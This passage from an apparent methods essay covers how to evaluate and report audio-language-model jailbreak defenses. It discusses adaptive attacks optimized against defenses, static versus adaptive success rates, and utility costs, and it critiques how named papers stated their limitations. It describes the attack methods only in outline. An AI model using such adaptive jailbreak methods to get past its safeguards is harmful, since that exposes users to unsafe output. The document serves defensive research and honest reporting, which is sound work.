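For comparison, they gave another copy ordinary safety training on harmful questions without the attack. They then attacked each finished model through its own weights, which makes the test adaptive. These are the results at the strongest setting with 50 optimization steps, with attack success taken as the share of unsafe answers:

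| Training of the larger model | Unsafe answers, no attack | Attack success rate | Average steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 40.9% | 87.9% | 8 |
| Ordinary safety training | 3.0% | 51.5% | 17 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0% | 28.8% | 19 |

The test used only 66 questions, so the last attack success rate has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The automatic judge is a bigger worry. It caught only 65% of the answers people had labeled unsafe, so all the rates are probably too low, although the same judge scored every model. Attack success fell much less on the smaller model, from 92.4% under ordinary safety training to 66.7% in its best adversarial run.

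By comparison, when Peri and colleagues defended a similar FLAN-T5-XL model with added noise, an adaptive attack still succeeded 68.2% of the time. That attack had twice as many steps and used different recordings, so the gap doesn't measure how much better training is. The direction of the gap is still what one would expect, since training can change how the model responds to a perturbation, while noise can only disturb the perturbation.

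It is unknown how much adversarial training hurt performance for harmless users. Alexos and colleagues object that preprocessing defenses can hurt utility, but they don't report answer quality, word error rate or refusals on harmless questions for their own defense. Their relevance score, which rose from 83% to 86% on the larger model, measures whether answers to the attacked harmful questions were on topic. A model that had learned to refuse everything would also have given no unsafe answers in the test without an attack.

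The results suggest that training on harmless questions can be compatible with safety. Attacks on the larger model succeeded 81.8% of the time when training included 25,000 harmless examples, but only 28.8% of the time when it included all 160,000. For the smaller model, 50,000 examples worked best.

*SecPO* (2026), a better-documented result for text models, uses adversarial training to fine-tune them against prompt injection. On Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for the earlier trained defense MetaSecAlign, and utility stayed comparable to the undefended model's. The attacks were the designers' own, so other attacks may succeed more often. Prompt injections are also easier to distinguish from benign input than jailbreaks are, because a model can recognize a planted instruction partly by where it appears, whereas harmful and harmless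 questions both come from the user. Even so, the result is evidence that a defense can become much more robust to adaptive attacks without a visible loss of utility.

### The curve that is missing for audio-language models

To draw a trade-off curve under adaptive attack, an evaluator has to optimize a new attack at each defense strength and measure benign utility at the same strengths. An attack optimized at one strength and replayed at another is partly static again. The audio-language studies come close in different ways:

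| Study | Adaptive attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | Noise at 24 dB | No noise, 60 dB and 30 dB |
| Jin and colleagues | One setting of ALMGuard, on one model | Several band counts |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | None | Several shares of neurons |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi | One setting of each input defense | The same settings |
| Feng and colleagues | One setting of each defense, with a weakly adaptive search | The same settings |

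Feng and colleagues plot attack success as a curve against the number of tries the attacker gets, with the defenses held fixed.

*Dompteur*, which tests a speech recognizer, comes closest to providing the missing curve. Eisenhofer and colleagues raised the filter's threshold in steps, removing more audible sound each time, and trained a new recognizer for each step. Their attacker knew everything about the system, could change the audio without limit, and tried to make the recognizer transcribe 50 clips as a chosen sentence. A dash means that the paper plots the word error rate but doesn't print the number.

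| Filter threshold above normal hearing | Successful attacks out of 50 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 50 | 6.10% |
| 3 dB | 50 | – |
| 6 dB | 46 | – |
| 9 dB | 27 | – |
| 12 dB | 2 | – |
| 13 dB | 2 | – |
| 14 dB | 0 | 7.83% |

Word error rate rose with the threshold, and most of the protection appeared between 6 and 12 dB. The filter would have looked useless if tested only at 3 dB and perfect if tested only at 14 dB.

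The zero can't be the worst case, since an attacker with no limit can play a recording of the target sentence. The curve shows only what the search by Eisenhofer and colleagues found. At 9 dB, the search succeeded on 23 clips with its largest steps but on only 4 with its smallest, so it was probably getting stuck. The filter may have contributed, because the gradient is zero for any sound it removes, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient that making the sound louder would get it through. The filter does seem to have served its purpose of making attacks audible. In the successful attacks at 12 dB and above, the added noise had more energy than the speech.

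Research on text defenses has measured how utility changes as robustness increases. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains a detector for AI agents and varies how much weight the training gives to adversarial examples. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the detector cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to below 10% with almost no loss of utility, and to 0% with a modest loss.

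No known study reports such a curve for an audio-language model with an inference-time defense. The claim that stronger settings trade benign utility for robustness to adaptive attacks is therefore an inference from utility losses measured at several strengths, falling success of static attacks at those strengths, and scattered adaptive results at single settings. The inference could be wrong. The curve might have a stretch where robustness improves with little loss of utility, like the one for the text detector. It might also be flat, so that a stronger setting lowers utility without improving robustness. The three mild audio treatments that Jin and colleagues attacked on LLaMA-Omni fit the flat case, since each lowered the answer score and none reduced adaptive attack success, but each was tested at only one strength.

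## How to state the trade-off as a limitation

A defense paper rarely reports a full trade-off curve, but it may report two or three points. Readers can use those points only if they know what kind of attacker was tested, how much effort the attack involved, and how much utility benign users lost at the same setting. A good limitation statement lists these facts together, along with the claims they rule out.

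### What the statement must contain

| What to state | What a reader may wrongly infer without it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's knowledge of the model and the defense | A low static rate also applies to somebody who has read the paper |
| The attack budget and the judge | The reported rate is a ceiling, or is comparable with another paper's |
| Static and adaptive success at the same setting | The fall in static success is the protection an operator will get |
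| Benign utility at that setting | An operator can have the protection of a strong setting and the utility of a weak one |
| The change in both at a stronger setting | Turning the defense up would fix the problem cheaply |
| Sample size and uncertainty | A difference of a few points is real |
| Models and attack types not tested | The result also holds for reworded requests or for other models |
| The claim that the results rule out | The abstract's claim of robustness still stands |

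Carlini and colleagues already gave some of this advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which recommends that defense papers state a precise threat model and report accuracy without an attack.

Mismatched settings, such as those Peri and colleagues used for their adaptive and helpfulness tests, are easy to overlook because every number in the paper can be correct.

An operator who reads about a high adaptive attack success rate will probably consider turning the defense up, so the paper should report what the stronger setting would achieve against a newly optimized attack.

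The statement should name the judge because an attack can exploit it. Nasr and colleagues warn that the classifiers that label answers as harmful are machine learning models, so an optimized input may cause them to label a harmless answer as harmful. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Without such a check, an adaptive attack success rate could be too high as well as too low.

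For sampling error, the usual 95% interval for a rate $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ requests is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

If an attack succeeds on 124 of 200 requests, the rate is 62% and the interval runs from about 55% to 69%. The formula works badly near zero, where static results often fall. One success in 200 gives an interval from −0.5% to 1.5%. The checklist of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which Jin and colleagues reprint with their answers, includes a warning against such impossible error bars. With no successes, the interval has zero width, even though an attack with a true rate of 1.5% would fail on all 200 requests about 5% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids both problems.

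### Three papers and their claims

*SpeechGuard*, *ALMGuard* and *SPIRIT* all disclose facts that count against their defenses, but they differ in where those facts appear and in how well the main claims agree with them.

| Paper | Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | Noise is "a viable solution" to jailbreaks | Noise stops most attacks built without it, but an attacker who knows about it can succeed on most requests with a louder perturbation |
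| Jin and colleagues | ALMGuard has "strong robustness against adaptive attacks" | ALMGuard resisted one adaptive attack better than five other defenses did on one model, and the attack still succeeded about two times in three |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | The defenses "remain effective" against a highly capable attacker | Patching with activations from clean audio stopped recordings optimized against the undefended model |

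Peri and colleagues deserve credit for running an adaptive test in such an early study and for publishing a bad result. They admit in the main text that an attacker who knows about the noise can "evade the defense, albeit with reduced success", and a footnote points to an appendix for the numbers. There they report the 68.2% success rate, plot success against the number of optimization steps, and warn that a longer attack might do better.

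But the claim that noise is a viable solution comes just before that admission, and the abstract mentions only that the countermeasures reduce attack success. The limitations section covers possible errors by the automatic judge, the small range of models, and the decision not to release the models and training data, but not the adaptive attack. Someone who reads only the abstract and the limitations, as is common, would conclude that the defense works.

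According to the same appendix, noise reduces the usefulness of models with strong helpfulness by at most 15%. This figure doesn't apply to S-FlanT5, the model in the adaptive test.

Jin and colleagues reported their adaptive test in the main text. They gave the attacker full knowledge and ran the same attack against all six defenses, which makes the comparison fair. They also released their code, included examples of harmful requests that got past ALMGuard, and disclosed that their results come from single runs.

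The section that reports the test correctly concludes that ALMGuard has the strongest resistance of the six defenses evaluated, but the paper's introduction changes this to "strong robustness". That overstates the result, because all six defenses let through most attacks. The limitations paragraph covers only semantic attacks, and says only that the defense "has room for improvement". It could have reported that persuasive framing still succeeded 36.0% of the time with the defense, compared with 41.2% without it.

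*SPIRIT* reports no results under adaptive attack. Its limitations section acknowledges the extra computation that the defenses need and describes answers in which the model complies first and refuses afterward, which Djanibekov and colleagues counted as successful attacks. Elsewhere, they explain why they used clean audio when testing patching and warn that their phrase-matching judge can label meaningless output as safe.

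These last two disclosures are useful, but they appear in the description of the experiment, far from the abstract's claim that the defenses improve robustness by up to 99%. The limitations section doesn't mention that nobody attacked the defended model directly. This gap is harder for a reader to fill than the one in *SpeechGuard*, because *SpeechGuard* reports the adaptive success rate in its appendix and *SPIRIT* doesn't report one anywhere.

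### From a vague sentence to a useful paragraph

Suppose a team has built Defense Z, an invented defense that alters some frequency bands of the incoming audio. The team has measured how it performs against an attacker who knows about it, and its draft ends with this sentence:

> Defense Z may be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

"May" suggests that the answer is unknown, but the team knows it. "Stronger" suggests an attacker with unusual resources, but the successful attack had the same budget as the failed one and differed only in being optimized with the defense in place. The sentence also doesn't indicate how vulnerable the defense is, and it would be true of any published defense.

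Replacing the guess with the result gives "An attacker who knows about Defense Z succeeds on 62% of harmful requests." This is already much better. But a reader still can't tell whether 62% is an improvement on having no defense, what the defense costs, or whether a stronger setting would help. The full version could read as follows, with every figure invented:

> (This example is invented.) Defense Z does not reliably stop adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defense works. We tested 200 spoken harmful requests on one open model and read every answer that the automatic judge labeled harmful. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 162 requests (81%; 95% interval 76 to 86%). With Defense Z at our default setting, recordings optimized against the undefended model succeeded on 6 (3%; 1 to 6%). We then gave the attacker the model's weights and the defense's settings, and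 optimized the audio with the defense running. This attack succeeded on 124 requests (62%; 55 to 69%). All attacks had 1,000 optimization steps, one attempt per request and no limit on loudness. The default setting raised word error rate on read speech from 6.9% to 8.7%. At a stronger setting, a newly optimized attack succeeded on 82 requests (41%; 34 to 48%), but word error rate rose to 26%. We did not test reworded requests, repeated attempts or other models, and we did not measure benign refusal rate.

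The paragraph gives readers the numbers to work out the trade-off, which the vague sentence did not. In the static test, the defense appears to lower attack success by 78 points, but in the adaptive test it lowers it by 19, so about three quarters of the apparent protection disappears. At this setting, the defense adds 1.8 points to the word error rate. The stronger setting lowers attack success by another 21 points but adds 17.3 points to the word error rate, which few people who need a transcript would accept.

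The improvement from 62% to 41% is probably real. If the two tests had used separate sets of 200 requests, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 11 to 31 points. Because both tests used the same requests, the team could compare the outcomes request by request, which usually gives a narrower interval. Readers can do the same if the team publishes the outcome for each request, which doesn't require releasing the recordings or the harmful answers.

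The undefended rate is easy to leave out, but without it a defense that does nothing, such as smoothing in the adaptive test by Jin and colleagues, can look effective.

If there is only room for one or two sentences, they should give the static rate, the adaptive rate and the loss of utility at the same setting. The attacker's full budget and the list of untested attacks can go in the experimental section, as long as the claims in the limitation don't go beyond what those details support.

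### The abstract has to match

A paragraph near the end of the paper can't correct an abstract that promises something else. The team's original abstract might say:

> Defense Z reduces attack success from 81% to 3%, with a negligible effect on speech recognition.

Both figures are accurate, but most readers will assume that they describe protection in general. An abstract consistent with the invented results would say:

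> Defense Z reduces the success rate of attacks built without knowledge of it from 81% to 3%. When the attacker optimizes against the defense, 62% of requests still succeed. The defense also raises word error rate from 6.9% to 8.7%.

The new version is more than twice as long but is still only three sentences. It omits "negligible" because a rise from 6.9% to 8.7% means about a quarter more word errors. That may not matter for setting a kitchen timer but could matter for dictating a prescription, so the paper should report the numbers and let readers decide. Claims of robustness in the title, introduction and conclusion need the same correction. A ranking can stay if it is accurate and appears with the rate under adaptive attack.

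*ALMGuard* shows how much this correction can matter. Its abstract reports an average success rate of 4.6% for advanced attacks on audio-language models, but that figure covers only the static form of AdvWave, averaged over four models. The average over all six static attacks was 14.6%, and the adaptive version of AdvWave succeeded about 66% of the time on the one model where Jin and colleagues tried it. An operator who chose the defense because of the 4.6% figure would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who had downloaded the published code.

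The NeurIPS checklist covers claims before it covers limitations. Under its guidelines, the claims in the abstract and introduction should match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalize. Authors may also mention a goal they haven't reached, if they make that clear. The team could therefore write that it wants a defense that withstands informed attackers, and that Defense Z does not yet do so.

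### Measured, untested and proven

Readers need to know whether a paper measured a weakness, suspected one without testing it, or proved a limit on one. The word "may" tends to blur these differences.

A paper should report a measured limitation in the past tense, with a number and the test conditions, as in "The attack succeeded on 62% of 200 requests." The 95% interval of 55% to 69% accounts only for random variation in which requests were sampled. A better, untested attack could succeed more than 69% of the time.

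The same reasoning applies when an attack fails. Nasr and colleagues argue that an experiment can't prove that a defense is robust and can only fail to show that it is broken. If the adaptive attack on Defense Z had succeeded on only 5% of requests, the team should write "our adaptive attack succeeded on 5% of requests", not "Defense Z limits attackers to 5%".

An untested limitation has no measurement to report, so the statement should name the missing test, such as "We did not test reworded requests." The team can add a prediction if it gives the reason, for example that Defense Z alters only the sound, so it is unlikely to stop a misleading story. The team should not present the untested case as settled, as Djanibekov and colleagues do when they call tests against weaker attackers unnecessary. A more accurate sentence for their paper would be "We did not test attacks optimized with our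 defenses running, and our results do not show how well the defenses would withstand them."

A proven bound needs its assumptions, the exact quantity it limits, the inputs it covers and a numerical value. For a smoothed version of Defense Z that puts its decision to refuse or answer to a majority vote over noisy copies, the team might write:

> (This example is invented.) For 150 of 200 recordings, we certified with 99.9% confidence per recording that a change to the waveform cannot alter the decision to refuse if the change is more than 65 dB quieter than the speech. The certificate does not cover louder changes or new recordings.

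Such a certificate and a 62% adaptive success rate can both be correct, because the attack may succeed using changes much louder than the certificate covers. A reader who sees only the certificate could easily think it rules out the attack.

Some proofs don't produce a usable number. Jin and colleagues say their bound on harm to benign use supports the claim that ALMGuard preserves performance. A safer claim is that, under two assumptions about how smoothly the model responds, the change in its loss on harmless tasks grows at most in proportion to the number of altered bands, but the size of the change is unknown. The measured word error rate is much better evidence about utility than this bound.

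### Will reviewers punish candor?

Researchers may reasonably worry that a reviewer will cite the limitation as a reason to reject the paper. The NeurIPS organizers acknowledge this fear in their *paper information checklist*, but point out that it could be worse for the authors if reviewers discovered a limitation that the paper had left out. They also promise to tell reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations.

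NeurIPS also told reviewers in its 2025 instructions to reward authors for being open about limitations, and it repeats this for the 2026 evaluations and datasets track. Its main-track reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) include, under quality, whether authors are "careful and honest" about the strengths and weaknesses of their work.

Lack of space isn't much of an excuse either. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) makes the checklist mandatory but doesn't count it, or any appendices, toward the nine-page limit. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several language technology conferences, requires a "Limitations" section and doesn't count it toward the eight-page limit for long papers. Its checklist also expects a discussion of limitations.

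This guidance shows what organizers want, but reviewers may not follow it. Two of the three papers are mildly reassuring. *ALMGuard* appeared at NeurIPS with its adaptive result in the main text and a "No" on the checklist question about statistical significance, and *SpeechGuard* appeared in the 2024 *Findings of the ACL* with its adaptive result in an appendix. But nobody sees the papers that reviewers rejected, so two published examples can't show how reviewers usually respond.

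Admitting a limitation can also hurt a paper for a legitimate reason. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers still consider whether a submission handles a difficult task better than earlier work did. If Defense Z reduces utility as much as an older defense and stops fewer adaptive attacks, a reviewer may reject the paper on that evidence without breaking the promise not to penalize honesty. A team in this position could look for a narrower claim that its results support. For example, Defense Z might stop recordings optimized for a different system with less loss of utility than other defenses.

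The team might also consider submitting the work as a negative result, which NeurIPS lists as a type of contribution for 2026. The guidelines require a surprising finding grounded in deeper analysis, so a disappointing experimental result isn't enough. So many defenses have already been broken that one more would hardly be surprising. An explanation of why a whole family of audio defenses fails would have a better chance.

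This general guidance includes no instruction to report an adaptive attack, so authors have to work out how it applies to a defense. Under the checklist, they should point out strong assumptions and discuss what happens if they fail. A static test rests on the strong assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the defense. The adaptive success rate shows what happens when that assumption fails, so it belongs in the answer.

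### Does the statement help attackers?

The paragraph about Defense Z is of very little use to an attacker. It gives success rates and the attacker's knowledge and budget, but no recording, prompt or code. An attacker would learn that optimizing against the defense works, which is the obvious thing to try anyway. The paper's description of the defense is far more useful to an attacker, but removing it would make the paper useless to everyone else.

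The numbers are more useful to operators. If they read that informed attackers succeed on 62% of requests, they can add an output filter, limit the number of attempts or keep the system away from sensitive uses. They may do none of these things if they read only about the 3%.

Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument for publishing their attacks. They admit that others could misuse the methods, but think withholding them is more dangerous because people would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work. This argument is convincing for publishing success rates and general methods, but weaker for releasing a file of working attacks on a product in use, since anyone could replay those attacks without understanding them.

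Under the ethics code in the NeurIPS handbook, researchers who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. If a company already uses Defense Z, the team should contact it before publishing and give it time to respond. The code also calls for enough information to reproduce the results, which can conflict with caution about releasing working attacks. The team can resolve most of this conflict by publishing the defense's source code, the evaluation method and the outcome for each request, while sharing successful attack recordings only with researchers who need them to check the work.

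Withholding the defense itself weakens the evidence more. Peri and colleagues kept their models and training data private because of concerns about misuse, and acknowledge that this limits replication. It also prevents outsiders from running a longer adaptive attack on the same models. For academic work, Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, then release its code with an easy way for others to attack it.
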